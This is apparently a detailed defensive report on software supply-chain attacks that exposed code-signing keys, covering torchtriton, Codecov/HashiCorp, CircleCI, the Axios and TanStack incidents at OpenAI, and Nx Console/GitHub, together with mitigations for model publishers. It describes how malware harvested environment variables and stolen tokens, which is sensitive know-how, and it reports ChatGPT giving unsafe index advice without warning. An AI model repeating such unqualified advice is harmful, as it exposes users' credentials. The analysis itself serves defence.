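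Wiz counted over 3,000 downloads of the malicious package, compared with about 1.5 million for PyTorch's main package in the same period, or roughly 0.2% as many. The number of victims could be well below 3,000, since a pipeline may download the package repeatedly, automated scanners also download it, and some users never imported `triton`. But a single download onto a shared build machine could expose a whole team's credentials.

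The uploader described the package on PyPI as "not the real torchtriton package" and said it was there to find dependency confusion vulnerabilities. According to Wiz, the uploader later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this. The machine's name and the current user would have been enough to prove that the code had run, but the package also copied SSH keys and up to 1,000 personal files. Wiz sensibly advised victims to replace their credentials regardless of the uploader's motives.

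### Would the malware have taken a signing secret?

No stolen signing key appears in the published accounts, and the incident happened more than two years before the first stable version of the OpenSSF signing tool. In the hypothetical case analyzed below, an affected machine also signed models, and the malware collected exactly what PyTorch listed.

The size limit would not have protected a signing key, because an elliptic-curve private key takes up only a few hundred bytes. The malware would have copied a key in `.ssh`, or one in the home directory if it was among the first 1,000 files. PyTorch does not say how the program ordered the files or whether it searched subfolders, so it is unclear whether it would have copied a key inside a project folder.

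PyTorch gives the search pattern as `$HOME/*`, which normally skips hidden files and folders. This would explain why the malware had separate instructions for `.ssh` and the Git configuration. GPG keeps its keys in another hidden folder, so the malware probably didn't copy them. A key file with a passphrase would have been of little use to the attacker unless the malware also copied the passphrase from an environment variable or another file.

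**A key in an environment variable** would have been the most likely to be stolen, because PyTorch lists no limit on the variables the program collected. But a program normally receives only the variables given to its own process. A conversion script that imported `triton` earlier in the job would therefore have had the key if the pipeline set the variable for the whole job, but not if it gave the key only to the signing command.

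The malware could have copied an HSM password from an environment variable or a file, but the attacker would still have needed access to the hardware security module to use the signing key. If the module was plugged into the build machine, a stolen SSH key might have let the attacker log in and use it. As PyTorch described it, the malware only gathered data and sent it out, so the attacker would have had to come back to sign anything.

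Pipelines often pass cloud credentials in environment variables, which the malware would have taken. It would probably have missed the credentials that some cloud tools store in hidden folders. If a stolen token permitted signing with a key held by the cloud provider, the attacker could have signed from another computer while the token remained valid.

Under the rule from Soeiro and colleagues, the publisher should replace a signing key held in a file or a variable on an affected machine, even if the malware probably missed it. If an HSM or a cloud service holds the key, the publisher can change the password or token that gives access to it, then check the signing records for files it did not mean to sign.

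### One controlled index

The simplest defence is to give pip a single index. The option `--index-url` replaces PyPI with the organisation's own index, whereas `--extra-index-url` adds an index to PyPI. Brabban's tests show how much depends on this setting:

| Installer and setting | Package installed |
|---|---|
| pip, no index option | Public |
| pip, private index only | Private |
| pip, both indexes in either order | Public |
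| pip, private index only, then an update using both | Public |
| uv, both indexes | Private |
| uv, told to take the best version from any index | Public |

Uv is a newer installer that searches indexes in order. The first row shows a case that is easy to overlook, in which an engineer forgets the option and gets the public package. If the index is set in the machine's configuration, engineers don't have to remember it. Brabban also asked ChatGPT how to use a private registry safely, and it recommended `--extra-index-url` without mentioning the risk.

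A private index still has to supply public packages, and some forward requests to PyPI for names they don't hold. Brabban tested GitLab's version and considered it an improvement, because GitLab served the private package whenever it held one. GitLab's *Dependecy Confusion via Lookup Request Forwarding to PyPi.org* proposes turning forwarding off by default because it can have dangerous side effects. An index that forwards requests protects only the names it already holds. A laboratory that used such an index in December 2022 without first copying the genuine `torchtriton` into it could have received the malicious package through the index it trusted. It would have been safer to copy approved packages into the index and refuse requests for all other names.

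### Reserved names

After the attack, PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package with that name on PyPI. It also asked PyPI for ownership of the old name. These steps protect every user without requiring them to change their settings, so they suit a publisher whose packages strangers install.

But the publisher has to think of every name and reserve it before an attacker does. Stufft (2023) points out in *PEP 708* that a name may be too generic to reserve, or that the index may forbid people from claiming names defensively. The publisher must also keep the name after it stops using the package. Wiz describes two npm packages that Amazon's cloud division had used and that were later delisted. Attackers then claimed the names and published malicious versions.

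### Packages tied to an index

An installer can also record which index each package must come from. Pipenv, a tool that manages a project's Python packages, has done this since version 2022.3.23, according to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*. If `torchtriton` had been tied to PyTorch's index, the installer would have ignored a higher version on PyPI.

The rule has to cover indirect dependencies too. Users installed `torch`, which depended on `torchtriton`, so a user who applied the rule only to the packages they had named could have missed `torchtriton`. Pipenv also has a setting that searches all configured indexes when installing from a lock file, for organisations where some people cannot access every index. According to its documentation, this setting reduces the protection.

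### Hash-locked dependencies

A lock file records the exact version of each dependency and can include a hash of each file. When the installer has these hashes, it discards files that don't match before comparing version numbers. A malicious `torchtriton` 3.0.0 would have failed this check if the team had created its lock file before the attack.

This protection lasts until somebody updates the lock file. If the update searches both indexes, it can record the malicious file's hash, and every later installation will accept that file. This defence doesn't suit nightly builds well because their users want a new version every day. A release pipeline for signed models does not usually need daily updates, so it can keep the same lock file until a person has reviewed the changes.

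Pip 26.1 added experimental support for Python's standard lock file and a simpler way to set a minimum age for packages, according to the *Announcement* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip. Pip also turns on hash checking automatically when it finds a hash in the list of requirements. But pip 26.2 added an option to disable this automatic check (PyPA, *Announcement*, 2026), so a release team should make sure nobody has switched it off.

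### Python's own attempt at a fix

Someone has to set up each of these defences. Stufft wanted installers to protect users by default and, in February 2023, proposed PEP 708 (a PEP is a formal proposal for changing Python or its packaging). Under it, an installer that found the same package name on several indexes would stop with an error unless the indexes listed the packages as belonging together. A package's owner could list its other locations, provided that the lists at all of them matched. The operator of an index that only copied or extended another could mark it as such.

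In the `torchtriton` case, PyPI and PyTorch's index would have had no such agreement, so the installation would have stopped, which is much better for a release pipeline than a stolen key. Stufft acknowledged that anyone who registered a colliding name could then break other people's installations, so he recommended that installers also let users choose an index for each package.

The proposal was provisionally accepted, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. Only PyPI did. A PyPI administrator found that, of the 880 entries package owners had made since 2024, 813 pointed to source code repositories and only 13 to another index. Seven of those 13 came from one user.

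Moore, who was responsible for deciding on PEP 708, rejected it in April 2026 because almost nobody had adopted it (Moore, 2026, *Proposal*). He also argued that its existence had discouraged work on alternatives. A participant had suggested implementing it on NVIDIA's package index to encourage adoption, but Moore did not want support added only because the proposal faced rejection. The developer who had added it to PyPI said he ran out of time and funding before he could add it to pip.

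Moore hopes that index priority will work better, where an installer searches the most trusted index first and moves to the next only if it finds no suitable package there. The installer uv already works this way, and Moore said in the forum discussion that the feature was planned for pip. PyPA did not list it among the highlights of pip 26.2.

Index priority would have kept out the malicious `torchtriton` if users had ranked PyTorch's index above PyPI and PyTorch's index had offered a suitable version. If the trusted index has no version for the user's machine, or its owner has withdrawn the only suitable one, the search continues to PyPI. An outage can have the same effect, since pip currently warns about an unreachable index and continues with the others. Sarahan recommends that installers with index priority stop when an index is unreachable. A participant in the PEP 708 discussion objected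 that each user would still have to configure the order, whereas Stufft's scheme could have protected people who had never heard of dependency confusion.

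## HashiCorp, 2021: a signing key in the build environment

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud infrastructure. In 2021, some of its pipelines ran a script containing malicious code while a release-signing key was in their environment variables. The pipelines had downloaded the script directly from a supplier, so controlling which index pip uses would not have protected HashiCorp. HashiCorp found no sign that anyone had misused the key but replaced it, and many Terraform users had to upgrade as a result.

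### How the altered script reached the key

Codecov sells a service that shows developers how much of their code their tests cover. In 2021, customers' pipelines could download a script called the Bash Uploader from Codecov's website and run it to send their results to Codecov.

The attack began with a different leaked key. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the company had left a cloud storage key in a public Docker image, a packaged copy of its software for customers to host themselves. An attacker extracted the key from one of the image's intermediate layers and used it to edit the Bash Uploader.

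According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the attacker's altered version of the script was in place during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021. The only change was an added command that sent the repository's address and all of the job's environment variables to an outside server.

A customer discovered the change on 1 April by hashing the downloaded script and comparing the result with the hash on GitHub. The hashes differed because the attacker had changed the script in Codecov's storage but not the hash on GitHub. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted to not documenting it properly.

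Codecov repaired the script at once and told its customers, more than 29,000 businesses according to VentureBeat, on 15 April. The attackers had used the script to get into hundreds of customers' networks, according to investigators quoted in Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021). By the end of April, Codecov had obtained a list of some of the stolen variables. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called the list "non-exhaustive" in its alert *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), so a customer with no variables on the list could still have lost secrets.

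HashiCorp used the script in a small subset of its repositories and pipelines. The company's security bulletin, *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), reports that environment variables in these pipelines contained several secrets, including a GPG private key. HashiCorp used this key to sign lists of hashes for its downloads. These lists work much like the manifest in a model signature.

HashiCorp had revoked the key by the time it published the bulletin on 22 April. If the attacker collected the key on the first day, they could have had it for 81 days by then, including the three weeks after Codecov repaired the script.

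It is unclear whether the attacker got the key. The bulletin describes it as "exposed" in one place and "potentially exposed" in another, and does not say whether it was on Codecov's list. The case shows that a signing key was within an attacker's reach, but the theft is unconfirmed.

### Why this is the shortest route to a signing key

When a pipeline sets a signing key as a variable for a whole job, every tool in that job can read it, as in the PyTorch case. Codecov's script only needed to upload test results, but in HashiCorp's pipelines it could also read the signing key.

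A single command harvested the credentials and reached the key, so the attacker could skip the third of the five steps, which uses stolen credentials to get into other systems. The attacker did not have to break into HashiCorp's network, gain extra permissions on the runner or know that HashiCorp used the script. The same command collected variables from every affected customer, and the attacker could look through them later.

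The fifth step would still have taken some work. A thief could sign a false list of hashes on any computer, but would then have had to place the files on HashiCorp's download site or persuade victims to get them elsewhere. HashiCorp told customers to download its products only from the official site. That advice would not have helped if another stolen secret had given the thief access to the site. HashiCorp did not publish a list of the other secrets.

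### What HashiCorp checked

HashiCorp first checked the releases it had already published by examining logs, signatures and storage records and comparing the files with known good copies. It also reviewed activity in its source code repositories during the period of exposure. On 4 May it reported that it had finished its initial investigation and found no evidence of malicious changes to its source code or programs.

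HashiCorp's investigation found no misuse. That is good evidence about the files on its own servers but much weaker evidence about the key, because HashiCorp would have no record of anything a thief signed offline. Replacing the key was therefore the right decision.

The exposed key could not have produced every signature that HashiCorp's customers relied on. Apple and Windows programs had their own code signatures, Linux packages had a separate signing mechanism, and HashiCorp said none of these were affected. A thief could have used the key to sign a false list of hashes for a Windows program, for example, but not to give the program HashiCorp's Windows signature.

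### The cost of a key built into Terraform

Terraform uses plugins called providers to connect to services such as Amazon's cloud. It downloads them and checks their signatures automatically. In 2021, the code for this check contained HashiCorp's old public key. HashiCorp could publish a new key in a day, but each user had to update Terraform before it would recognise the key.

HashiCorp released updates for five Terraform release lines on 26 April. HashiCorp also described what would happen to users who did not upgrade:

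| Terraform version | Effect of the new key without an upgrade |
|---|---|
| 0.11.0–0.11.14 and 0.12.0–0.12.30, with fixed provider versions | Terraform continued to work |
| The same versions, without fixed provider versions | Signature checks could fail as new providers came out |
| 0.13.0–0.13.6, 0.14.0–0.14.10 and 0.15.0 | Terraform worked but labelled official providers "self-signed" |

HashiCorp signed existing provider releases with both keys to keep old installations working, according to HashiCorp's *Impact of GPG Key Exposure (HCSEC-2021-12) on Terraform Cloud, Terraform Enterprise*. This depended on old copies of Terraform continuing to trust the revoked key. Until users upgraded, a thief with that key could still have signed a provider that those copies would accept.

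Signature verification still failed for some users. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Error: unable to verify signature*, a reply suggested fixing the provider version, upgrading Terraform or skipping validation. Skipping validation was a bad choice while an attacker might have had the signing key. Other companies that supplied Terraform also had to act. Harness reported that the latest releases of its Armory Spinnaker product did not include the updated Terraform versions.

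HashiCorp made its next key change easier by using GPG subkeys, which make the signatures while users continue to trust one primary key. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2022-11* (2022) says the company generated a new primary key and two signing subkeys in 2021, then switched from one subkey to the other in April 2022. Users did not have to do anything. Because both subkeys existed in 2021, the public key HashiCorp gave users that year could already include the second one.

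The new key also caused problems in 2026, although nobody had stolen it. It was due to expire on 18 April, and HashiCorp announced in *HCSEC-2026-03* (2026) that it had extended the key to 2030 and that users should not need to act. But Fee (2026) reports in *HashiCorp GPG Key Expired* that several installation tools began to fail that weekend because they contained a copy of the key with the old expiry date. HashiCorp confirmed errors in its own installer and in part of Terraform, and released fixes.

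Model publishers could face the same difficulty. If an operator copies a publisher's public key into the software that checks models on a cluster, the operator has to update that copy when the publisher changes the key. Until then, the software may reject new models while still accepting anything signed with the stolen key.

### The CircleCI breach and the second round of keys

HashiCorp also ran some of its pipelines on CircleCI, a company that provides build machines and stores the secrets its customers' jobs use. In December 2022, an attacker put malware on a CircleCI engineer's laptop and stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. CircleCI (2023) reports that the attacker used the session to reach production systems and, on 22 December, copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data in storage, but the attacker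 also took the encryption keys from a running process.

On 4 January 2023, CircleCI told its customers to assume that an attacker had accessed every secret they had stored there. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) says the company replaced everything it had stored in CircleCI or connected to it. This included the signing keys for Linux packages, Windows programs and Apple software, three areas that were not affected in 2021.

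HashiCorp again found no sign of misuse. According to a reply in the forum thread *Hashicorp package repos and cloud-init*, HashiCorp revoked the Linux key because it could not rule out that someone had obtained it. Soeiro and colleagues apply the same cautious rule to any key on a compromised machine.

The effect of revoking a key depended on the platform:

| Signing key | Date revoked | Effect on software signed with the old key |
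|---|---|---|
| Windows | 5 January | It continued to work, because timestamps showed when HashiCorp had signed it |
| Linux packages | 24 April | It would not install on systems that had trusted the old key |
| Apple | 24 April | It would stop working the next time someone ran it |

HashiCorp started using new Linux and Apple keys on 23 January, then waited about 90 days to revoke the old ones so that users could download newly signed copies. If the attacker had copied the old Apple key on 22 December, it would have remained valid for another 123 days. HashiCorp promised to revoke that key sooner if it suspected misuse, but a carefully targeted attack might have gone unnoticed.

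The two incidents call for different defences. In 2021 the attacker's code ran in HashiCorp's pipelines, so checking the script's hash or keeping the signing key out of that job could have protected the key. In December 2022 the attacker took secrets directly from the build provider. Neither precaution would protect a key stored with the provider, because the provider must be able to decrypt the key to give it to a job. Using separate keys for separate platforms also helps less if one provider stores them all.

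HashiCorp does not say which of the three private keys were in CircleCI and which were only accessible through a connected system. The key for release hashes is not among the keys it replaced in 2023, which suggests that HashiCorp no longer kept that key in CircleCI. HashiCorp has also published software for connecting a GitHub pipeline to a signing service, according to Ecosyste.ms, a package directory. A pipeline that uses such a service never receives the key, so malicious code in the pipeline might misuse the key but could not copy it.

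### Should a model release sign from an environment variable?

Storing a signing key as a pipeline secret is popular because it is easy. HashiCorp itself recommends it to people who publish Terraform providers. *Publish providers* gives GitHub Actions as the preferred method and tells publishers to save their GPG private key and its passphrase as repository secrets. They copy a ready-made workflow, and GitHub then builds and signs a release whenever they tag a new version. Publishers don't have to sign each release by hand or maintain a signing server.

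The passphrase adds little protection in this arrangement, because an attacker who can read one secret can probably read the other. Even if the publisher gives both secrets only to the signing step, the private key still has to be on the runner when the job signs.

The small laboratory in the earlier example could repeat HashiCorp's mistake with a script that uploads benchmark scores. If the job sets the signing key as a variable from the start, the script can read the key. The OpenSSF tool also reads a raw key from a file, so the job has to write the key to disk before signing, and malicious code can then find it in either the variable or the file.

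A laboratory that must use a stored key should run the conversion and the benchmark upload in jobs that don't receive the key. The signing job should install as little third-party code as possible and check the hash of any script it downloads against a copy kept elsewhere. The laboratory should also keep the hashes of its released models outside the pipeline. HashiCorp could check its releases because it had good copies to compare them with. A laboratory without anything to compare against would not know which models were safe to sign again.

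These steps would have helped against Codecov's altered script but not against the theft from CircleCI. CircleCI recommends using identity tokens wherever possible so that customers do not have to store long-lived credentials with it. A model publisher could do this by signing with Sigstore, or by using an identity token to request a signature from a hardware security module. In *Code signing with HashiCorp Vault and GitHub Actions*, HashiCorp promotes using Vault, its secrets-management product, to issue short-lived signing certificates to a workflow. HashiCorp has a commercial interest in this advice, and someone still has to run and protect the system that issues the certificates.

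Convenience is a weak reason for a laboratory that is just starting to sign models to use a stored key, because with Sigstore it would have no long-lived key to look after. It is a stronger reason for publishers who cannot or do not want to use Sigstore's public services. They may reasonably accept a stored key for a while, but the harm from losing it will grow as more users build the matching public key into their own systems.

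## OpenAI and GitHub, 2026: signing keys exposed by dependencies and employee devices

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to replace its macOS signing certificate twice, and GitHub replaced the key that signs one of its server products. OpenAI's first replacement came after malicious code ran in its signing workflow, and the other two replacements came after malicious code ran on employees' computers. Neither company reported any misuse of its keys. The keys signed applications and server software, not models, but a company that signs models is likely to have the same kinds of workflows, repositories and laptops.

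### A malicious library in the signing workflow

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to make web requests. In March 2026, an attacker deceived its lead maintainer with a false identity, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to the maintainer, whom Openwall (2026) quotes. The attacker got malware onto the maintainer's computer, gained access to the project's npm account and published malicious versions of Axios.

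Datadog Security Labs (2026) found that the attack worked from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC on 31 March, when npm removed the packages. The attacker published them directly from the stolen account, whereas the previous genuine release had come from an automated GitHub pipeline. An installer that accepted only releases from the pipeline could have rejected the malicious ones.

A GitHub workflow that OpenAI used in signing its Mac applications was one of the systems that downloaded and ran the compromised Axios 1.14.1, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the credentials for getting Apple to approve them.

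OpenAI must be using "certificate" to mean a file that also contains the private key, because it warns that a thief could have used the file to sign software.

The attacker probably did not target OpenAI specifically. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that researchers linked the attack to a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency, and that the security firm Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines. As with the Codecov script, one malicious file reached many organisations, and OpenAI happened to run it close to a signing key.

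### Two faults in the workflow

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. An action in the workflow "used a floating tag, as opposed to a specific commit hash", and had no minimum release age for new packages.

An action is a ready-made step that a GitHub workflow can use from another repository. The workflow can specify the action's version by tag or by commit hash. Anyone who controls the action's repository can move a tag, such as `v6`, to different code. Git calculates a commit hash from the contents of the commit, so different code has a different hash. If an engineer pins the action to a hash, the workflow runs the same version until somebody edits the workflow.

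OpenAI does not explain how the floating tag led to the malicious version of Axios. The tag may have moved to a newer version of the action that required the new Axios, or the action may have installed the latest packages each time it ran. Pinning the action would have prevented the first but not necessarily the second, because a pinned action can still download new packages. A laboratory that pins its actions should also check whether they install anything when they run and, if so, whether a lock file fixes the versions they install.

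A minimum release age makes the package manager refuse versions published too recently. The malicious Axios version was online for about three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept it out of OpenAI's workflow, even with the floating tag. Of OpenAI's two fixes, this one more clearly addresses what happened.

### When the key enters the job

OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate. It cited when the malicious code ran, when the workflow supplied the certificate to the job, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". This suggests that Axios ran before the job received the certificate, though OpenAI has not published the times.

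Suppose the small laboratory's release job spends 39 minutes installing packages and converting weights, then one minute signing. A malicious package runs at minute 5. At that point, it can copy the signing key if the job has had the key from the start, but not if the job receives it only when signing begins.

The benefit depends on how the malware behaves:

| Malware's behaviour | Key present for all 40 minutes | Key present for the last minute |
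|---|---|---|
| Looks for secrets once, at minute 5 | Can copy the key | Misses the key |
| Looks for secrets once, at a random moment | Can copy the key | Has a 1 in 40 chance (2.5%) |
| Keeps running until the job ends | Can copy the key | Can copy the key |
| Runs as part of the signing tool | Can copy the key | Can copy the key |

The third row matters here because the malicious Axios installed a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A trojan that started at minute 5 and was still running at minute 40 could have stolen the key when it arrived. OpenAI's argument from timing is convincing only if something stopped the trojan or kept it away from the signing step. The unnamed mitigating factors may include such a safeguard. Datadog found that the Linux version crashed in containers, but companies usually sign Mac applications on Macs, so this bug may not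 have protected OpenAI.

On GitHub, setting the signing key as a variable only in the last step may not protect it from malware that runs earlier in the job, because a secret that the workflow refers to may already be in the runner's memory when the job starts. The laboratory could instead fetch the key from a separate store just before signing, but malware on the same machine might be able to make the same request earlier.

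A separate signing job on a new machine is safer, because malware from the conversion job is no longer running when the key arrives.

Although the certificate had likely not been stolen, OpenAI treated it as if it had. It hired a forensics firm, issued a new certificate and rebuilt its Mac applications. This was sensible because theft had not been ruled out and the key could be used to sign software for ChatGPT's users.

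### Certificates in the repositories

On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages through TanStack's own release pipeline. Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices. OpenAI found that the attacker had accessed some of the source code repositories these employees could reach and had taken "limited credential material" from those repositories.

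Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI also lists Android in its answers to users' questions. It does not say whether the attacker took the certificates, or whether passwords protected the private keys. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates and replaced them all as a precaution.

In the March incident, the attacker would have had to steal the certificate while a job was using it. A certificate stored in a repository is available at any time to anyone who can read that repository, including malware with an employee's access. Supplying keys late in the pipeline cannot protect such a copy. The laboratory in the earlier example would need to search its repositories, including their history, for copies of its signing key before it could rely on its pipeline protections.

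Signing keys can also end up in repositories by accident. Mozilla revoked a GPG subkey used to sign some Firefox and Thunderbird files after someone added it to a GitHub repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Mozilla Issues New Firefox GPG Key Following Exposure*. OpenAI does not explain why its repositories contained certificates.

### Why the new controls did not protect the two devices

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began to harden the credentials in its pipelines, set minimum release ages for packages and install software that checks the provenance of new packages. It was rolling these controls out in stages, and the two employees' devices did not yet have the new settings when the TanStack attack came, 41 days after the Axios one.

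OpenAI says the updated settings would have prevented the download. This claim is plausible for the minimum release age but less plausible for the provenance check. Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026), which covers a related attack on Nx, a toolkit for managing large codebases, reports that the malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance because they came from TanStack's real pipeline. A tool that checked only whether a package came from the expected pipeline would have accepted them.

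It was reasonable for OpenAI to start with the pipelines, since one had just exposed a key. But employees' devices also install packages, and they often have access to much more than a single release job does. OpenAI could have removed the certificates from the repositories, which would have reduced the harm from the second attack even without protecting every device in time.

### How long should an installer wait?

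The same TanStack attack infected an Nx contributor's computer while the contributor was installing packages for an outside project. That project had set a minimum release age of seven days, so the malicious package, which was 77 minutes old, should have been blocked.

The project used version 10.14 of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. Pnpm added support for minimum release ages in version 10.16, and the older version ignored the setting without a warning. Hsu recommends making the build fail if pnpm is too old. A team can also test the setting by trying to install a harmless package published that day.

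The right delay is a compromise. Hsu writes that any delay above zero would have blocked the TanStack package, but a one-hour delay would have let it through after 77 minutes. The following table compares three delays:

| Malicious package | Age when installed or discovered | One-hour minimum | One-day minimum | Seven-day minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack package on the Nx contributor's computer | 77 minutes | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
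| Axios 1.14.1 | Up to about 3 hours | Allowed after the first hour | Blocked | Blocked |
| `torchtriton`, if first uploaded on 25 December | Under 6 days | Allowed after the first hour | Allowed after the first day | Blocked |

A longer delay gives security firms and other users more time to find a malicious package, but it also postpones security fixes. A week is usually acceptable for a release pipeline if an engineer can make an exception for an urgent fix. A week's delay doesn't protect against malware that stays hidden longer.

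A minimum release age also applies only to the package manager that enforces it. Programs that update themselves through another channel, such as code editors, need their own setting.

### Apple's second check

OpenAI delayed revoking its old macOS certificate after each incident. It set the first revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the malicious Axios ran, and the second for 12 June, 32 days after the TanStack attack. A thief with the private key could have signed software throughout these periods. OpenAI accepted this risk because macOS normally blocks a downloaded application that has only a signature.

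Apple also expects developers to have their applications notarized. The developer submits the signed application to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues an approval. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded application that lacks this approval, even if it has a valid signature.

In the Axios incident, the workflow had access to both the certificate and the notarization credentials. A thief with copies of both might have been able to submit a malicious application under OpenAI's name. OpenAI therefore worked with Apple to stop new notarizations with the old certificate. After that, a thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT application, but most users' Macs would block it.

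This let OpenAI give users time to update. If it had revoked the certificate immediately, macOS might have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine applications signed with it. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

Notarization also gave OpenAI a way to check for past misuse that HashiCorp lacked in 2021. Developers must submit an application to Apple to have it notarized, so OpenAI could review every application approved under its old certificates. It found only the ones it expected. This is good evidence that nobody got a fake application notarized, but someone could still have copied the key.

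A user can still choose to open an application that macOS has blocked. An attacker could distribute a fake application with instructions for overriding the block, and the OpenAI signature might make those instructions more convincing. OpenAI told users to avoid installers from emails, messages, advertisements and third-party sites.

Notarization did not protect the other platforms. OpenAI said it was working with platform providers to prevent misuse and that users of its Windows and iOS applications did not need to do anything. It gave no revocation date for its Windows certificate and did not describe a second check like notarization for Windows.

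Because of the two rotations, Mac users who updated ChatGPT Desktop promptly in April had to update it again. In April, OpenAI listed version 1.2026.051 as the earliest with the new certificate. In May, it listed 1.2026.118 as the last with the outdated one. The certificate that OpenAI replaced in May therefore seems to have been the one it introduced after the Axios attack.

Some businesses also had to change their security settings. A business can allow OpenAI's applications by OpenAI's Team ID, which identifies the developer to Apple, or by the fingerprint of a particular certificate. The Team ID stayed the same, but OpenAI told businesses to update any rule that checked the fingerprint.

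A model publisher who signs with a raw key or an ordinary certificate has no equivalent of notarization. The OpenSSF tool does not require a third party to approve a model before accepting it, and Sigstore's public log does not scan models or withhold approval. A model hub could add a second check by refusing to distribute a model until the publisher confirmed the release through a separate account. An attacker with a stolen key would then also need access to that account, but the check would not protect users who downloaded the model elsewhere.

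### From a code editor to GitHub's repositories

The Nx contributor's infected computer led to a third exposure. The malware stole a token for GitHub's command-line program. Within a minute of the installation, the attacker had used the contributor's access to push a malicious change to one of Nx's repositories, and Nx did not notice. On 18 May, the attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor, under the contributor's name.

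Nx Console had 2.2 million installs and a verified publisher badge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious ‘Nx Console’ VS Code Extension* (2026). Microsoft's marketplace accepted the malicious version after automated checks that included a basic malware scan. A maintainer discovered the attack only because the marketplace routinely emails publishers about every new version, and this maintainer was not expecting one.

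The malicious extension was on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes and on Open VSX, an alternative marketplace, for about 36. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx recorded roughly 6,000 activations, and the two companies were still trying to explain the difference when Hsu published the post-mortem. Microsoft's figure may have left out automatic updates.

Even the smaller number would have been enough, because one of the affected computers belonged to a GitHub employee. VS Code updates extensions automatically by default. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), Raphael Silva of the security company Aikido said that extension marketplaces have no waiting period between publication and installation. A developer who had set a seven-day delay for packages could still have received the malicious extension within minutes.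 The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) recommends that high-security environments turn off automatic extension updates and allow only approved developer tools.

When VS Code started it, the extension fetched a credential stealer from a commit the attacker had planted in Nx's official repository. This shows a limit of pinning actions to commit hashes. Pinning keeps the code from changing, but a commit's presence in an official repository does not prove that the maintainers approved it. An engineer should review the code at a new hash before pinning to it, especially if someone else proposed the hash.

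The stealer collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and GitHub tokens, among other secrets. It could also read a 1Password vault if the user had an active session in 1Password's command-line program. Nx now forbids developers to use GitHub's command-line program directly, and Hsu recommends using a password manager to supply that program's token only when needed. Hsu's approach would remove the stored token that the TanStack malware found, but malware like that in Nx Console could still get the token from an unlocked vault.

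Hsu identifies another failure, which is that any core contributor could release a new version of the Nx Console extension without another person's approval. Nx already required approval for its main products but had not extended the rule to this extension, much as OpenAI had not extended its package settings to every device. Nx now requires a second person to approve each release and has pinned the actions in all its repositories.

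### What GitHub confirmed

GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) contains a first statement from 20 May and an announcement about the signing key from 26 May. The two make different kinds of claim, so it helps to separate what GitHub found from what it did as a precaution:

| Question | GitHub's answer |
|---|---|
| Did a malicious extension compromise an employee's device? | Yes |
| Did the attacker copy internal repositories? | Yes, according to its assessment at the time |
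| How many repositories? | The attacker's claim of about 3,800 was "directionally consistent" with the investigation |
| Did the attacker reach customers' own repositories? | GitHub had no evidence of this |
| Did the attacker copy the signing key? | GitHub did not say, but replaced the key out of caution |
| Did anyone tamper with the software GitHub distributes? | GitHub said that all the binaries it hosted were valid |

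The number of repositories therefore comes from the attacker, and GitHub has supported it with qualifications. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeats the number as fact. GitHub's statement does not name the extension, but Nx's chief executive confirmed that it was Nx Console.

The GitHub key signs GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. GitHub said it was replacing keys because of "the repositories that have been attacked". This suggests that a copied repository contained the key or something that gave access to it, but GitHub may have replaced the key only because it could not rule this out. GitHub promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation, but none turned up in several searches. No one has publicly confirmed that the key was stolen.

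GitHub told administrators to install the new public key immediately, because servers without it would reject future updates. OpenAI could rely on Apple to block fake applications while users updated, but GitHub did not describe a similar second check for Enterprise Server. For a thief with the old private key, the main obstacle would have been getting a fake update to an administrator, who has to start the installation by hand. GitHub therefore told customers to download updates only from its official address.

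To install the new key, administrators download a script from GitHub and run it, partly with full control of the server. GitHub published the script's hash on its blog, but its example commands don't check the hash before running the script. A hash comparison exposed the altered Codecov script, so administrators would do well to add this check.

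## TanStack, May 2026: signing with a stolen short-lived identity

HashiCorp and OpenAI kept long-lived signing keys where outside code could reach them. Keyless signing leaves no such key to steal, but an attacker can still use the signing job's identity. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of TanStack's JavaScript packages in about six minutes. Every version carried valid provenance, a signed record of the source, builder and workflow that produced it. The attackers had run their code in TanStack's release job and stolen its identity token.

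### How outside code reached the release job

TanStack released its packages through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts an identity token from one particular workflow, so the project doesn't have to store an npm password. Outsiders could not start that workflow, but the attackers used an unsafe trigger and a shared cache to get their code into it. SLSA, a project that writes guidelines for securing software supply chains, has analysed how they did this.

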